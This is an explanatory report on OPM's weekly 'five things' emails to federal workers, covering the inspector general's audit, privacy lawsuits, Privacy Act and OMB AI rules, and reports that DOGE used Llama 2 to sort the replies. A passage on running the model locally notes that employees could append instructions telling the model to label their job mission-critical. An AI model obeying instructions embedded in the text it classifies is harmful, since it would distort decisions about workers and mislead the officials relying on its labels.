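The weekly request faded before OPM cancelled it. Steakin (2025) reported in *Tech issues hit DOGE's '5 things' email requirement for federal employees* that replies from employees at several agencies bounced in late March because OPM's mailbox was full. The Environmental Protection Agency made the task optional that month, and the National Institutes of Health dropped it in April. The Defense Department followed in May, according to CBS News' *Trump administration officially ends "5 things" emails for federal employees*.

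A few agencies continued the five-bullet emails. Axios' *The Elon Musk DOGE legacy that just won't die* (2025) quotes a Social Security employee who was still replying by OPM's deadline in June as saying, "I have never gotten a response from anyone." An employee of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where the administration had halted most work, had stopped replying because they were tired of reporting that they had nothing to report. An OPM spokeswoman told Axios that the practice was "vital to maintain accountability and transparency".

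Less than two months later, on 5 August, OPM ended the five-bullet emails. Kupor reasoned that managers should already know what their staff are working on and have other ways to find out. Three days later, Kupor (2025) wrote in *Supporting Agencies Through Change* that managers could keep asking for five bullets if they found them useful, but OPM would no longer keep a central inbox.

In a memo of 8 August, which the OPM Office of the Inspector General reprinted, OPM's chief information officer, Greg Hogan, gave the agency's view that the weekly request had inspired employees to work harder, made them reconsider whether their work was valuable, and helped to create a "performance based culture". He cited conversations with the officials in charge but gave no measurements. Every benefit he listed would come from employees having to write the bullets, even if no person or model read them.

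## Privacy, security and the law

OPM had to store the replies before DOGE staff could run any software on them. The OPM Office of the Inspector General examined how the agency stored them and issued an interim report on 24 September 2025. The auditors concluded that senior managers had overridden the agency's security and privacy controls so that they could email the workforce quickly.

The auditors do not mention Llama 2 or any other AI model. This is only weak evidence against Wired's account, because they were examining how OPM had launched and protected the system, and they first saw it demonstrated on 22 April, more than two months after the resignation offer closed. They promised a final report at the end of the audit.

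### The checks OPM skipped

OPM normally requires staff to submit a proposal before they change its network. Two boards of specialists review the proposal, and staff test the change afterwards. Neither board evaluated the mass email system. Hogan, the chief information officer, and Ezell, the acting director, approved it themselves because the project "had a very short timeframe to deliver". OPM has a faster emergency procedure, but it is for repairing existing services.

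A new federal system also needs an authorisation to operate, in which an official reviews its protections and accepts its security risks. OPM never sought one for the email system. It argued that the system was part of its government-wide personnel database, which already had an authorisation, because emailing the people in a database was "a natural extension" of it. The auditors disagreed because the two had no permanent connection. Shortly after the launch, OPM's technical staff recommended testing the system's protections as soon as possible, but by 4 August OPM still had not tested them properly.

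The auditors thought that replies might be stored in Microsoft mailboxes, on the technical expert's laptop and in archived storage. OPM had also shared replies through OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service, with several officials whose security clearances the auditors did not know. OPM had no procedure for finding or handling sensitive or classified material in the replies. The first five-bullet email told workers to leave out classified information but did not mention sensitive information. Later emails ruled out both without defining "sensitive". Workers had one business day to answer the first email, and many thought their jobs depended on replying, so some may have written more than they should have.

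Harmless replies can also reveal a lot in bulk. If thirty people at one laboratory all mention travelling to the same test range, a reader learns something that no single reply discloses. Watson Coleman (2025), a Democratic member of Congress, raised this risk in a letter to OPM, citing a Washington Post report that officials at the military's Cyber Command were worried about it. OPM had particular reason to be careful, because hackers had breached the agency about a decade earlier and stolen the data of millions of federal employees. The auditors wrote that the email system had brought back similar weaknesses.

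### OPM's defence and the disposal of the records

OPM rejected five of the auditors' six recommendations. It argued that the review boards only advise the chief information officer, who had considered the effect on the network himself, and that most organisations routinely email all employees at once. This explains who could approve the system, but it doesn't make up for not running the tests. OPM also said it had told workers not to send classified or sensitive personal information, although the first email had mentioned only classified information.

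OPM's main answer was that it had shut the system down. The auditors closed four recommendations for that reason, but left open the recommendation that OPM find out whether the system held sensitive or classified information.

The auditors also complained of obstruction. OPM managers questioned their plan for a risk assessment in March and asked for a full audit instead, which helped delay the first demonstration by 41 days. At that demonstration, an OPM official repeatedly stopped the technical expert from answering questions, and another official interrupted the second demonstration. OPM answered none of the auditors' eight information requests on time and gave complete answers to only two. It blamed new staff and the switch to an audit, and agreed in principle to improve.

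In his shutdown memo of 8 August, Hogan wrote that the system's copies of email records had "fully served their purpose" and that he would authorise officials to dispose of them under National Archives guidance. He described some as "intermediary records", which staff use to create an official record and then no longer need, and others as short-lived records that agencies generally keep for less than 180 days. He wrote the memo four days after the auditors issued their draft, while the audit and a lawsuit over the system were still under way.

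The memo authorised disposal but does not show how much OPM deleted. At least some replies survived, since OPM was releasing its own employees' replies in 2026. Hogan did not mention scripts, prompts or labels. If OPM used a model's labels to compile its list of resignations, those labels would seem to fit his description of intermediary records. They would also be the best evidence of what the model did.

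### What running a model locally protects

If DOGE staff ran Llama 2 locally, as Wired reported, they kept the replies away from outside AI companies. But most of the weaknesses the auditors found were inside OPM, and running the model locally would not have fixed those.

Sorting the replies, even with a locally run model, could have added to the security risks, because a foreign intelligence service would find the script's table of who wanted to leave the government more useful than a mailbox of unsorted email. Running the model locally also doesn't stop employees from trying to influence its output. An employee could end her five bullets with an instruction to label her job mission-critical, and models of that period sometimes followed such instructions.

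### The two privacy impact assessments

Section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to assess the effect on privacy before it develops technology that collects identifiable information. The agency must also do so before it starts certain new collections of information that ask ten or more people, not counting federal employees, the same questions. OPM launched the email system without an assessment. Two federal employees sued on 27 January 2025 and asked for an emergency order on 4 February. OPM produced an assessment the next day.

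OPM maintained that it had not needed a privacy impact assessment because the system held information only about federal employees. The wording of the E-Government Act partly supports this argument, since it excludes federal employees when it describes new collections of information, but not when it describes new technology. OPM relied on 2003 guidance in which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, limited the requirement to systems holding information about members of the public.

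Even on that reading, some facts counted against OPM. FedScoop's *OPM calls to dismiss email server lawsuit, issues missing privacy assessment* (2025) reports that employees of the Library of Congress, which belongs to the legislative branch, received a test email. The plaintiffs alleged that messages had also reached court staff, contractors and state employees. OPM had published privacy assessments for other systems that held only federal employees' data, though an agency can choose to do more than the law requires.

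In its 5 February privacy assessment for the governmentwide email system, OPM called replies "explicitly voluntary" and said that workers could opt out by not answering. On 24 February, it told agencies that replying to the five-bullet email was voluntary. Four days later, it replaced the assessment without announcement, as FedScoop's *OPM quietly swapped out privacy assessment for governmentwide email system* reported. In the new version, OPM still said that workers could decline to reply, but added that the consequences "will vary depending on the particular email at issue". Workers could not have known from these statements what would happen if they ignored the next email.

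Judge Randolph Moss dismissed the lawsuit on 22 December 2025, in a decision published as FindLaw's *Doe v. Office of Personnel Management*. He held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning that they had not described an injury that would entitle them to sue. He rejected each of the three injuries they claimed:

- They said that OPM had denied them information about the system. Moss followed earlier rulings that section 208 exists to make agencies think about privacy and gives the public no general right to information.
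- They feared that hackers would steal their data. The only personal data they identified were their government email addresses, and they had to show a substantial probability of harm. Moss found that the system's hasty launch raised "reasonable questions" but did not establish that.
- They claimed an interest in seeing OPM obey the law, which everyone shares and which is therefore not enough.

Moss did not decide whether OPM needed an assessment or whether either version was adequate. He also had to judge the complaint as the plaintiffs wrote it on 7 February, two weeks before the first five-bullet email and seven months before the auditors' report. The plaintiffs later argued that the bullet points contained sensitive information, but none of them claimed to have sent any. Because Moss dismissed the case without prejudice, they could file a new one.

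The plaintiffs had also asked Moss to punish OPM and its lawyers for submitting a false document. He refused because nothing showed that OPM or its lawyers had reason to think the 5 February version was false when they filed it. He thought OPM had probably changed its position later in the month, after Trump and Musk posted about the emails.

### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 covers records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier. The agency must publish a notice describing what the records contain, how it uses them and who may receive them.

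OPM said in its first assessment that email systems are not "generally" subject to the Act, according to The Record's *OPM asks judge to dismiss federal workers' lawsuit*. OPM repeated this in the 28 February version but named four existing notices that would apply if the Act did, including those for general personnel records and performance files.

The claim about email systems is harder to accept here than for an ordinary mailbox that staff search by subject or date, where it may be true. OPM had to identify which workers had resigned, and it expected to share information about particular employees with their agencies regularly, so someone had to look up replies by person. A table of labels beside workers' addresses would fit the Act's definition even more closely.

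Whether the existing notices were enough probably depends on the email. A resignation belongs in a personnel file, so the notice for general personnel records could reasonably cover a reply of "Resign". Weekly accounts of a person's work are closer to performance records, but an AI-generated assessment of whether the person's job should exist does not clearly fit either category. The auditors raised the narrower problem that OPM may have broken the rules if any reply contained classified information, because the personnel notice describes its database as an unclassified system.

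The Act also requires agencies to keep any records they use to make decisions about people accurate and complete enough for those decisions to be fair. OPM told workers that they could correct a mistaken reply through a manager or human resources officer. It did not describe a way to correct a label that OPM had attached to a reply, and a worker who did not know about the label could not have asked for a correction.

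Inside an agency, the Act lets employees see records they need for their work. The unions in the New York case over access to OPM's personnel data are contesting how far that permission extends. In their *Plaintiffs' Notice of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, they asked the court to bar OPM from using an employee's "need to be prepared" for future events as a reason to grant access. A ruling for the unions would make it harder for OPM to give a team of engineers access to workers' records before deciding why the engineers need them.

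### The unions' claim and the "mission-critical" firings

On 23 February 2025, the day after the first five-bullet email, unions expanded their California lawsuit over the firing of probationary workers to challenge the email too. They argued that OPM had never before required all federal workers to send it reports, and that under the Administrative Procedure Act it had to publish the requirement and take public comments first, according to JURIST's *US federal workers amend lawsuit challenging new federal reporting requirement* (2025). OPM weakened that argument a day later by telling agencies that replying was voluntary.

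The claim appears to have ended without a ruling. The unions won on 12 September 2025, but *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) contains declarations and orders only about the firings. In a filing published by NTEU (2025), a federal workers' union, the plaintiffs described the judgment as final "on all claims". The government appealed within days, according to *American Federation of Government Employees v. United States Office of Personnel Management* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse).

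The judgment is still relevant to NBC's report because OPM had just used the label "mission-critical" to decide who kept their jobs. It gave agencies until 17 February to dismiss probationary employees they had not identified as mission-critical, and agencies dismissed 25,406 people in less than a month. OPM's template letter gave each person's performance as the reason, but Judge William Alsup found no evidence that anyone had considered it. When the head of the National Transportation Safety Board said that all 20 of her probationary employees were critical to public safety, an OPM adviser allowed her to keep them, writing "Fine to exempt them."

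OPM sent the first five-bullet email five days after that deadline. The timing makes it more plausible that someone at OPM wanted a quick way to apply the same label to everyone else, though the court describes officials settling exemptions by email and phone.

Alsup ruled that OPM had no authority to order other agencies to fire their probationary employees, and he permanently barred it from ordering them to fire anyone, with a narrow exception. If a model at OPM had labelled a nurse's job at a veterans' hospital not mission-critical, OPM could not lawfully have made the Department of Veterans Affairs dismiss her, because that decision belonged to the department.

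### Federal rules on AI in employment decisions

OMB also sets the rules for agencies' use of AI. In February 2025 a Biden-era memo, M-24-10, was still in force. It set stricter requirements for "rights-impacting" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or opportunities. It presumed that AI used to decide hiring, firing or performance management was rights-impacting. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* (2025) shows that agencies were applying such presumptions when Trump took office. The memo's deadline for testing these systems and assessing their effects had passed in December 2024.

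On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced the memo with M-25-21, which calls such systems "high-impact" and keeps the "principal basis" test and the presumption about hiring and firing. Agencies must either follow minimum safeguards, obtain a waiver or document why the use does not meet the definition. They had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, and by then OPM had abandoned the five-bullet email.

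Using Llama 2 only to count acceptances would almost certainly have fallen outside both memos, because a total does not determine what happens to any particular worker. It is less clear whether the memos covered using its labels to list the people who had resigned. A worker's departure was based on her own email, but if nobody read it, OPM was relying on the model's label to know what she had written. The rules would clearly have covered using AI to judge whether jobs were mission-critical, as NBC's sources described, if officials had relied on the answers to decide whom to dismiss.

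An official's signature would not have changed that. Kupor's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advised agencies to look at what actually justified a decision. The AI's output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently checks the underlying documents and reaches her own conclusion, but it is if she merely approves the output. Kupor was writing about hiring, 18 months after the emails, and giving OPM's interpretation of OMB's rules, but his reasoning applies equally to dismissals.

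### OPM's AI inventory

Agencies must publish a yearly list of their uses of AI, and OPM posts its list on its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* page. The list is poor evidence of what happened to the replies, because OPM could have left both uses off it without breaking the reporting rules.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report some common uses of commercial AI collectively, including "prioritizing and categorizing incoming emails". OPM might have reported the sorting of resignation replies this way, but it would have had to list any high-impact use individually. The guidance also covers uses that are in development, in a pilot, in operation or retired, where a retired use is one that appeared in the previous year's list. A project that began in January 2025 and ended before the December deadline fits none of these categories, although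 OMB told agencies to include a use if they were unsure.

OPM tightened its own rules in the same month as the auditors' report. Ashmore (2025) wrote in *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* that an AI system at OPM must now have a security assessment and an authorisation to operate before deployment, and an initial privacy review if it handles personal information. Ashmore, then OPM's acting chief AI officer, also described a board that can suspend systems that break the rules. Under these rules, DOGE staff would have had to document a model before using it on the replies.

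### Questions from Congress

Democrats on the House Oversight Committee wrote to OPM's inspector general in February 2025 with concerns about unauthorised access to federal systems. Norbert Vint, the acting inspector general, replied that his office had added parts of their request to its existing work and had begun assessing the risks of OPM's new systems, according to NewsNation's *OPM inspector general investigating DOGE emails, access to agency data*. That work led to the audit.

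In her mid-March letter, Watson Coleman asked OPM whether it was using an AI program to review the five-bullet replies and, if so, which one. She also asked who at OPM and DOGE could see the replies, and whether anyone outside the government could. She wanted answers by 24 March. In late July, Kupor told a reporter that the use of AI had been "very light", but he did not name a model.
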